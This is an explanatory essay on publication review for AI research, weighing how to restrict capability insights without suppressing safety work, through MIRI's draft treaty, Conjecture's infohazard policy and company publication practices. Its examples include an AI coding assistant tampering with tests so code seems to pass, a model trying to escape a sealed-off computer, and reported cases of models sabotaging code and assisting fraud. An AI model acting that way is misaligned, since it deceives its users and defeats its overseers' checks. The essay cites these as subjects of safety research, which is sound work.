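# Designing review criteria that restrict AI capability advances without suppressing safety research

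## What a reviewer of AI papers would have to decide

In publication review, a government, a journal or the author's employer checks a research paper before it appears and can delay, cut or block it. Nuclear physicists and microbiologists have worked under versions of it for decades, but AI researchers mostly have not. They post papers, code and datasets openly, and their leading conferences have pushed them to share more. Some people who fear that AI systems are growing dangerous faster than anyone learns to control them want to restrict papers that contain a capability insight, meaning a finding that lets someone build a more capable general AI system, or build the same system more cheaply. They would leave safety research alone, meaning work to reduce the risks of AI systems.

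The conflict between restricting AI research and keeping it open predates the current alarm. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI supports both. One of its principles favours restricting publication where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another holds that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all." A rule that restricts capability insights and spares safety research might satisfy both principles, but only if a reviewer can distinguish the two by reading a manuscript.

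### How a published method raises capability

Language models use computing power, or compute, in both training and inference. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of text and other data. In inference, someone runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. More compute generally makes a model more capable. A better method, which a paper can describe, can produce the same improvement without the extra compute.

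*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats such progress as either less training compute for the same capability or more capability from the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the saving as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method takes C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method takes C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute.

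Gains come from several places:

- **The design of the network.** In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which displaced an older design called the LSTM that reads text one piece at a time.
- **The training recipe.** An optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Changing it gave Gundlach and colleagues a gain of less than 2.
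- **The data.** Under the so-called Chinchilla rule, developers increase the amount of data and the size of the model in equal proportion as compute grows. Earlier advice had put less of the extra compute into data.
- **Inference.** "Reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer on a problem.

Developers can use such findings quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a better training algorithm can go straight into the next training run, and that more efficient inference lowers running costs at once. The combined effect is large, though nobody has measured it well. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

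That spread matters because a reviewer would have to judge one paper's contribution in advance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on how much compute the developer has. In their small experiments it was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and they put it at roughly 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017. Gains from different improvements also overlap, so a set that should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold compute saving delivered 7.9-fold when the researchers combined them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 7.2-fold for the transformer. Eight years after the transformer paper, specialists could still put its effect at 7-fold or 77-fold, probably using different baselines, and a reviewer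 in 2017 would have had only the manuscript and some small experiments to judge it by.

Capability insights can also come from groups with far less money than the richest companies. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that developers limited to eight H100s, a high-end AI chip, could have produced half of them. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, an amount many university groups can afford.

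### What counts as safety research

Three branches of safety research matter most here. Alignment researchers try to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant that cannot fix a program may tamper with the test so that the program seems to pass, and an alignment researcher might change the training so that the assistant reports its failure instead. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model is about to state something false, and use it to warn of false statements. Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hard task inside a sealed-off computer and count how often it tries to get out.

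Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes alignment researchers, who must show what nobody can make a system do, from mainstream researchers, who show what it can do. This helps describe the two research cultures, but it sorts studies by their aims, and readers can use a finding in ways its author never intended. Researchers call a finding dual-use when it serves both safety and capability, or both defence and attack. A method that stops a coding assistant from faking its tests, for example, makes the assistant both safer and a better product. An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Some safety researchers also apply the word to findings that speed up AI capabilities.

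### Intent, subject and effect

People who argue about restricting research often treat three questions as one: what the authors intended, what the paper is about, and what publishing it changes, given what others already know.

An invented paper shows how far the answers can differ. A university group wants people to be able to follow a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that a monitor can catch a bad plan early. The group trains a general-purpose language model using a second model that grades every step for clarity. Human readers then catch more of the errors the group has planted. In an appendix, the group adds that it threw out the practice problems on which the grading model was unsure, and that the main model then reached its old mathematics score with a third of the training compute. In this example, the large AI companies have graded reasoning steps for years, but nobody outside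 the group has thought of throwing out those problems.

A reviewer who goes by intent publishes the whole paper, because the authors set out to make models easier to monitor. A reviewer who goes by subject rejects it, because it presents a new method for training general-purpose systems that saves a lot of compute. A reviewer who goes by effect publishes everything except the appendix, because only the appendix contains anything new to developers. If a company had already put the same filtering trick in its public code, the reviewer who goes by effect would publish the same manuscript in full, while the other two would have no reason to change their decisions.

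Of intent, subject and effect, intent is the weakest guide. Authors can write a safety motive into any introduction, and even a sincere motive doesn't change how much compute a finding saves. Two reviewers can judge a paper's subject from the manuscript and compare their answers, but the subject doesn't show whether the finding is new to anyone. Effect is closest to the reason for restricting papers, but it is also the hardest to establish, because companies keep many of their methods secret and a reviewer may be unable to find out what others already know. Scher (2026), who favours restrictions, concedes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that predicting the downstream effects of research is "inherently difficult".

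Whittlestone and Ovadya report the sceptics' argument that restricting publication may have little effect, because if a technology is attractive enough, some other group will develop and release it anyway. They answer that a delay can still help if it gives people time to build defences, as it does in computer security. This is persuasive for a software flaw, which someone can patch. It is less clear what defences people would build during a six-month delay to a cheaper training method, although the delay could give safety researchers more time.

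### Who reviews, and what a reviewer can order

States have the strongest powers. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes information on nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone creates it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. Scher and colleagues want an international body with a "Research Controls" division that would interpret and update the boundaries of restricted AI research. Scher lists review before publication, which automated classifiers might speed up, among 28 ways to check that countries obey such rules, but leaves open which research should be restricted. Some state bodies only advise. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of up to 25 experts, can ask for changes to biology papers but cannot compel them.

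Journals and conferences see many more manuscripts and have much less power. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) describes how NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist that prompts authors to consider the harm their work might do, and set up an ethics review board. But AI researchers often post a paper online before any conference has accepted it, so rejecting it does very little to stop it from spreading.

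The employer reads the work first and knows most about it. Wasil and colleagues describe one AI company that sorts its information into secret, private and public, with a rule on who may see each. But an employer also has reasons unrelated to danger for keeping work private. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on what employees may say. Companies may also try to control what outsiders publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, although both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. An unnamed source told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial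 intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Evaluation is safety research, so such control hampers work that the proposed rule is meant to spare.

Governments and employers sometimes act together. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". VandeHei (2026) added in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. He also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, which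 examined academic cryptography papers in the 1980s, scrutinizes unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows.

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide any release into its content, timing and distribution. Any reviewer can act on each of these, so the choice is wider than approving or rejecting a paper.

A reviewer worried about a paper's risks could ask for cuts, a delay or limited circulation, and refuse the paper only as a last resort. In 2011 the biosecurity board recommended cutting critical details of the method from a paper on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such experiments for about a year, and the journal *Science* eventually published the article. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2, publishing it in stages over nine months, smallest version first, to watch for misuse. Scientists who discovered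 a new form of a lethal nerve toxin limited the circulation of its genetic sequence, which they left out of their first paper but gave to colleagues to speed up work on an antitoxin.

OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public that weaknesses in cryptography exist. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research. Anyone who runs a website can act on the warning without knowing the methods. It would be harder to publish a paper on AI training while withholding the method, because the method is usually the whole result.

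Wasil and colleagues add a reason to prefer delay when in doubt, which is that a reviewer can still release a withheld finding later, but nobody can take back a published one. They also grant that outside researchers find flaws in work they can read, so holding back a safety paper for months delays that scrutiny.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can wrongly restrict a harmless paper (a false positive) or let through a paper with a dangerous capability insight (a false negative). Stricter review tends to produce more false positives and fewer false negatives, and how many of each depends heavily on how rare the dangerous papers are. False negatives are easier to discover, because other people can build on a published paper and someone may eventually trace a more capable system back to it. Few people outside the authors' own circle find out about a false positive, because those who might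 have used the paper never learn that it exists.

Both definitions depend on harm, and therefore on the effect of publication. Intent and subject matter to a reviewer only as evidence of that effect, and people disagree about how much weight to give that evidence. Some, including Scher and colleagues, would list and ban the kinds of research that advance general AI capabilities, so a paper's subject would largely determine whether it is allowed. Others would have reviewers judge each result by its likely effects, whatever its field. Still others would keep publication open because they expect review to do more damage to science and safety than the papers it stops would.

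## The view that dangerous research can be listed and banned

The most detailed plan for restricting AI research by category comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress toward such systems, perhaps for decades. Most of its fifteen articles deal with chips, training and inspections, but Article VIII lists the research that countries would have to monitor or ban.

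### Why a limit on computing power would not hold

The draft limits training by counting operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Anyone planning to use more than 10²² would have to report the run and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below that, people could train any model they liked, and they could keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored.

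A cap on training compute doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. A developer who stayed at the cap would by then get a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods. To keep capability where it was, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is below the level at which monitoring begins, and 16 H100s could do that much training in three days. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Restricting what some thousands of specialists may work on looks milder than monitoring consumer computers.

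Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. The paper cites a 7.2-fold reduction in computing from the transformer, which equals about two years of ordinary progress from one idea, and a jump like that could come with little warning. The paper also raises the concern that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far less computing.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, whose data cover the main stage of training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of roughly threefold and fourfold a year. Progress may have sped up since. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, counting the later stages of training and measuring how little computation newer models need to match older ones. At 16-fold, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations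 would fall below the monitoring level in about 20 months, instead of a little over four years. These estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. But the argument holds without a precise rate, since even halving the computation needed each year would cut it 32-fold in five years.

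Research restrictions would not have to be perfect, either. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, five years would bring only as much progress as six months do now. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed would then fall by a factor of 1.7 over five years instead of 243, and a cap could still work after a drop that small. This estimate is crude, because one good idea can outweigh years of small ones.

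Chip inspectors could not enforce such a ban by themselves. About half of the innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep sixteen unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight. Enforcement would therefore also have to cover researchers and their papers. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

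### What Article VIII restricts

The article applies to research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute that developers need;
- ways to spread training across many places, outside monitored facilities, or to get around the caps;
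- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The entry on training methods covers most capability insights. The list isn't closed, since the draft introduces it with the word "includes".

The Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would sort all restricted research into Controlled and Banned. Countries would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent Banned research and could not assist or share it, which the draft says includes teaching and publishing. A university course on a Banned method would therefore put the country in breach. Article VIII contains no test for deciding whether a topic is Controlled or Banned.

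The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and revise it as the field changes. In an urgent case, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the boundary immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, approved it. Under Article IX, each country would set penalties and provide a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

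A clear advantage of a list over judging each finished paper is that researchers can ask whether a project is allowed before they start it. Scher proposes that they register plans for Controlled work in advance, mainly so that nobody does forbidden research by accident. If a reviewer waits for the results, the author may already have spent a year on them.

A boundary that can move overnight takes away some of this advantage, because a paper could be legal when submitted and banned before publication. The speed may also be hard to achieve in domestic regulation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual process for a major US regulation, in which the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposal, the public gets 30 to 60 days or more to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the comment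 period, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of the rest of the process.

### Nuclear secrets as the model

Scher and colleagues model Article VIII on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the start, a rule known as "born secret". Under the original 1946 act, the Atomic Energy Commission decided what people could safely publish, and the rule applied to private and university scientists as well as government ones. A US agency still settles everyday questions about what the rule covers, and Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division to do the same for AI.

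Secrecy in nuclear physics started with the scientists themselves. Mark and Scher recount that physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers in 1940. The most important was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Withholding that one result may have slowed a dangerous rival. The physicists judged the finding by what Germany could do with it, years before any law listed the subject as restricted.

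In 1954 Congress loosened the law so that companies could develop nuclear power, and allowed officials to release data that posed no "undue risk". Officials had to judge the effects of disclosure to apply that standard, so even the classic rule restricting information by subject relies partly on a judgement of consequences.

Scher and colleagues concede that American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. The one direct test came in 1979, when a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter that revealed the material, and the Supreme Court never ruled.

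A publication ban would be harder to defend for AI research. Mark and Scher, who support classifying dangerous AI research, expect US courts to treat such a ban as a "classic prior restraint", an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the nuclear case, the government could point to the bomb, but Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They add that classifying research is not enough, because the government must still go to court to stop a publisher. If they are right, an American judge would want evidence that the specific paper would cause harm, not just that it falls into a banned category.

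Enforcement would be harder too. Someone who learned how to build a bomb still needed materials that few people could get. Mark and Scher point out that people can share AI research and begin AI development from a personal computer.

### What the draft does for safety research

The halt is supposed to give alignment researchers time. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending it should be a strong alignment field that has, over years, solved the problems it takes on. Yet Article VIII has no exemption for alignment, interpretability or evaluation. It expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Alignment is not an application in this sense, and most alignment researchers study general-purpose systems.

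Article VIII restricts only work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, so anyone may still publish safety research that does neither. Researchers who only examine a finished model, as many in interpretability and evaluation do, would usually be allowed to continue. Those who change how developers train a model would be more likely to face restrictions, because a new alignment method is also a new method for training general-purpose AI. How often such methods also raise capability is an empirical question, but when one does, its safety purpose carries no weight under Article VIII.

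The other articles help only a little. Article III sets up the Research Controls division without mentioning alignment. Under Article IV the technical body may make exceptions for "safety evaluations", but these only let approved groups exceed the limits on training runs. They do not lift the restrictions on research or publication. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also describes them as permission for specialized training runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes". It ends by calling research into the safe design of superhuman minds "urgently needed", but does not list that research among the permitted kinds.

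Article IV also creates an obstacle by limiting any run above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list. A team with a new way to train honesty into a model could try it freely below that level, which is about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The team would have to get the method onto the list before testing whether it still worked in a larger run.

In practice, inspectors might treat anything new as suspect. Scher suggests that AI tools could screen the code of high-risk organizations, and gives an example of a possible report: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". The example includes no assessment of whether the algorithm makes a model more capable. A tool that worked this way would flag every original alignment method that involves training, producing a false positive whenever it blocked a harmless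 one.

The drafters may have left out an exemption for safety research because a broad one would let developers publish almost any improvement in training by describing it as safety work. But the drafters could have avoided that problem with a narrower exemption, for example one for studies that leave a model's training unchanged.

### Where "significantly" begins

The proposal gives two reasons for using numerical caps to limit training runs. Caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. Article VIII has no numerical caps for research, and it requires reviewers to make much the same prediction when they decide whether a method would significantly increase capabilities toward a level that no system has reached.

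The phrase "dramatically reduce" is hard to apply to small gains that accumulate. The invented paper on clear reasoning, whose appendix cut training compute to a third, would match a year of average progress, and many reviewers would call that dramatic. Few would say the same of a method that needs 1.2 times less compute, a reduction of about 17%. But six such methods would together cut compute to a third if their gains multiplied fully, so reviewers who judged the six papers one at a time could pass all of them and let through a year's progress. Real gains overlap, so it would probably take more than six methods, but reviewers would face the same difficulty.

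Scher and colleagues seem to have noticed this. In their notes on the article, they write that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable. This wording covers the six small papers, but it also drops "significantly" and "dramatically" and replaces "would" with "might". It therefore covers a great deal of ordinary computer science, and any safety method with a possible side benefit to efficiency or capability. A reviewer who followed the article and one who followed the notes would disagree about many papers.

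The two also differ on subject matter. The notes extend the ban to advances in inference, while the article's entry on capability mentions only training methods. A paper on a better way to prompt an existing model might fall outside that entry, although the authors acknowledge elsewhere that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better.

A list that worked well for algorithms might still miss improvements in data. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent savings may come from better data rather than new algorithms. The draft's definition of the methods used to build leading models includes choosing and generating data, so Article VIII could probably reach such work. But Scher grants that improvements in data may be hard for an agreement to define and classify.

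### Replies to the charge of overreach

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the only way to keep a halt from failing. They hope for negligible damage outside AI and accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Alignment, interpretability and evaluation researchers work within AI, so broad restrictions there could block their research too.

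They respond to the fear that governments would abuse these powers by arguing that an unchecked race is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the United States already restricts publication of nuclear research, and that keeping the powers narrow, sharing them among countries and using them openly would lower the risk of abuse. Scher's later paper still lists suppression of legitimate research among the dangers of enforcement, and he warns there that well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly.

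Some critics share Scher and colleagues' fear of superintelligence but would rather slow AI development than halt it, and they object that a research ban would hold back alignment too. Alignment researchers learn from experiments on capable models and could use such models as assistants, so extra years may be worth less to them if the models stop improving. Scher and colleagues answer that handing alignment research over to AI might work, but relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might be misaligned. The disagreement is about how dangerous the next few generations of models would be to study. If they would be safe enough, the ban would deprive alignment researchers of their best experimental subjects.

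Barnett, a co-author of the draft, thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, and wants them aimed narrowly at general capabilities. But he expects rules for human researchers to become far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. A company could then improve its training methods without writing a paper for anyone to review against a list.

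## The view that each result must be judged by its likely effects

Some organizations have for years reviewed their own AI research one finding at a time, because they doubt that anyone can tell from a finding's subject where it will lead. One is MIRI, whose governance team now wants states to ban research by category. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy that the organization adopted in November 2018. Under this policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

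MIRI's researchers were looking for clear concepts for thinking about alignment, and they used two comparisons from mathematics to explain why they couldn't predict the effects of publishing their results. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation. If alignment theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine-learning methods that can. If alignment theory turned out to be more like probability theory, it might open new lines of capability research many years later. MIRI couldn't tell which kind it would produce, so it favoured delaying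 publication, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Staff who expected to publish had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. This is weak evidence because it rests on the impressions of people at one organization who already worried about the problem. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks too. Recruiting, raising money and getting outside criticism would be harder, and other people might waste time rediscovering what it knew. It is unclear whether MIRI still applies the policy to its technical research.

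### Conjecture's three labels

The most detailed public rules come from Conjecture, an alignment start-up with roots in EleutherAI, an open-source collective that builds language models. EleutherAI decided case by case what to release, and would not have put out a model of unprecedented size or one that beat the best existing models. But its members worked in public, which made it hard to keep a discovery quiet while they decided what to do with it. In 2022 Connor Leahy, who helped found both groups, said that EleutherAI would keep working in the open and that Conjecture would release things only by deliberate choice.

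Leahy thought serious alignment work would almost certainly lead to capability insights. He argued that poor alignment is one of the main limits on how useful current models are, so even partial progress could remove a bottleneck. A model that reliably does what its user asks is more useful than an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), dated 29 July, applies only to information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It works like this:

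1. When a project starts, its leader meets the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy. They go over what information the project covers, where it already exists in writing or code, who knows it and who should. Then they agree on a label.
2. Only listed individuals may know about a **secret** project. Listed groups, such as the staff of another alignment organization, may know about a **private** one, though nobody may post about it or put it in a paper. Anyone may know about a **public** one.
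3. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Technical or conceptual projects that could "conceivably" lead to capability progress should start as secret in any case.
4. Each secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely.
5. A member who wants to let someone new into a secret project asks the project leader and then tells the other members. If one of them objects, Leahy decides. If nobody objects, he can still refuse.
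6. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator must agree. To make a private project public, all the members must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

Conjecture was still looking for those outsiders when it published the policy. It was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, among others.

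The secret label depends on keeping the number of people who know small, and Conjecture gives the arithmetic for why. If each person independently keeps a secret with probability p, then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. If each person is 95% reliable, a group of thirty has a 21% chance of keeping the secret, compared with 77% for a group of five.

Conjecture treats new training code and techniques as infohazards. It does the same with the news that it uses, or is merely interested in, a technique somebody else has already published, on the grounds that such news draws attention to the technique. There are far more published ideas than anyone can try, so a developer may learn something valuable from seeing which one a capable group has picked. A reviewer who checked only whether a method was already published would miss this risk.

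The policy is much more precise about who decides than about how to decide. Almost any work on language models could conceivably lead to capability progress, so a literal reading of the third step would make nearly everything secret. In a worked example for staff, however, an employee may discuss an idea freely if it would help alignment and has only a low chance of raising capabilities. Conjecture promised better guidelines on choosing labels after a few months' trial. The policy was still on the company's website in 2026, but it is unclear whether Conjecture still follows it.

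### Anthropic's weighing of benefit against acceleration

Anthropic has to make these choices while building some of the most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers interpretability, evaluation and other work on whether those methods succeed.

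Anthropic does not consider any research area safe to publish as a class, according to Chris Olah, one of its co-founders. He was replying to a reader who asked why the company didn't keep some alignment and interpretability work private as well. Olah said Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish because he thought that would be irresponsible.

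Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model shows how a judgement based on likely effects can change over time. Anthropic trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The model's subject and purpose had not changed, but releasing it would now do less to advance the field.

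Olah's rule is hard to apply because safety benefits and capability acceleration have no common unit. A reviewer might guess that a paper would make a dangerous failure slightly less likely but also bring more capable models forward by a week. To compare these effects, the reviewer must also estimate how much danger a week of acceleration adds. A reviewer who expects catastrophe under present methods will estimate far more danger than one who expects alignment to be fairly easy, so the two could agree about everything in the paper and still reach opposite decisions. Olah also did not promise that Anthropic would publish whenever the benefit was larger.

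Later evidence is incomplete. Anthropic still had the 2023 statement on its website in 2026 and did not appear to have replaced it. When Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved there from Google DeepMind, he described a simpler division in *Career Update* (2025). He wrote that people at Anthropic treat safety as research, which they publish, and training better models as product work, which they don't. He thought everyone needed safety too much for any company to treat it as a competitive advantage. He also acknowledged that he had received special assurances about his own work.

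Anthropic publishes new training methods when they serve safety. Its *Alignment Science Blog* for July 2026 includes a method for confining a language model's dual-use knowledge to separate modules that can be switched on or off. A reviewer who judged that paper by its likely effects could approve it, even though a restriction on all new training algorithms would have blocked it.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

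Some people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic think that even Conjecture and Anthropic release too much. In their view, researchers should keep nearly all ideas about AI, including interpretability results, to themselves or share them only privately with trusted colleagues. They judge each finding by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and they think it almost never does.

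Supporters of this view argue that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and with far more money, so most of those who can use a published idea will use it to build stronger systems. They also argue that a few changes can turn a plan for an aligned system into a plan for an unaligned one. Finally, they argue that alignment takes longer because more of its steps have to happen in sequence, so alignment researchers gain more from extra time than from extra papers.

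They differ most clearly from Conjecture in how they reason about small contributions. They think any help to capabilities counts, however small, because the total risk is the sum of many small contributions and each researcher controls only their own. They apply the same reasoning to ideas already in circulation. If 85% of the people who could use an idea already pay attention to it, they argue, an article that raises the figure to 87% still does harm. They admit that silence would make alignment research harder, but think the present openness is worse.

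Critics of the strict view have answered with arithmetic. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for each one who works on safety, and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by about 10%. Accidental help from safety papers should add less than that, or 2% if it is a fifth as useful as deliberate capability work. If keeping safety research private would halve its progress, publication would have to double the speed of capability research before secrecy came out ahead, even by the strict view's test of which side gains more.

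The result depends heavily on how much secrecy is assumed to slow safety research. If working privately slowed it by only 5%, secrecy would be justified if publishing accidentally helped capabilities research by a little over 5%. The averages may also obscure rare findings with enormous effects. Defenders of secrecy point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the preferred ones. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into a popular product, though people dispute how much it sped up the field. The underlying disagreement is about the value of current alignment research. Someone who thinks this research has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe would see little harm in slowing it down.

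A more useful reply for a reviewer is that people who build AI systems see far more ideas than they can test, and mostly ignore those without experimental support. They lack knowledge of which ideas work. If that is right, a speculative essay on alignment carries little risk, and a reviewer should concentrate on measured results. In the invented paper on clear reasoning, the dangerous part would be the saving measured in the appendix. This view is hard to reconcile with the demand for silence about all ideas, but it fits quite well with Conjecture's concern about revealing which known techniques it had chosen.

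### When secrecy also pays

A company has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best training methods from competitors. Anthropic's stated reason in 2023 was to avoid accelerating progress, and Carlini's in 2025 was that work on such methods belongs to products. Any of these reasons would lead the company to withhold a training method, so an outsider who sees it do so learns almost nothing about why. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 statement, objected that the statement leaves out the large incentives to accelerate that the company, its funders and its staff would face.

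In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on research papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's commercial edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The company blocked other papers entirely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. These internal rules are known from staff accounts, and it is unclear whether they still apply in the same form.

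DeepMind could embargo a cheaper way to train Gemini for either safety or competitive reasons. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A finding that Gemini does badly on some task doesn't make anyone's system cheaper to train, so a fear of acceleration can't easily explain the decision. Concern about misuse might explain delaying a paper on a security flaw, but it is unlikely to explain delaying an unflattering comparison.

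Carlini's experience supports the same conclusion. He left DeepMind in March 2025, a month before the newspaper report, because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He studies how attackers can make models misbehave, and believes such research should be open by default. He says he managed to publish only by forcing his papers through, whatever the rules said. Colleagues with less standing probably couldn't have done that, and the harmless papers they gave up on would be false positives.

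Papers about a company's own failures are a better test of its motives than papers about training. A company that restricts research only out of caution should still let its staff publish unflattering evaluations, unless they reveal a method of attack. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. It therefore passes at least part of this test, though readers can see only the failures a company chooses to publish.

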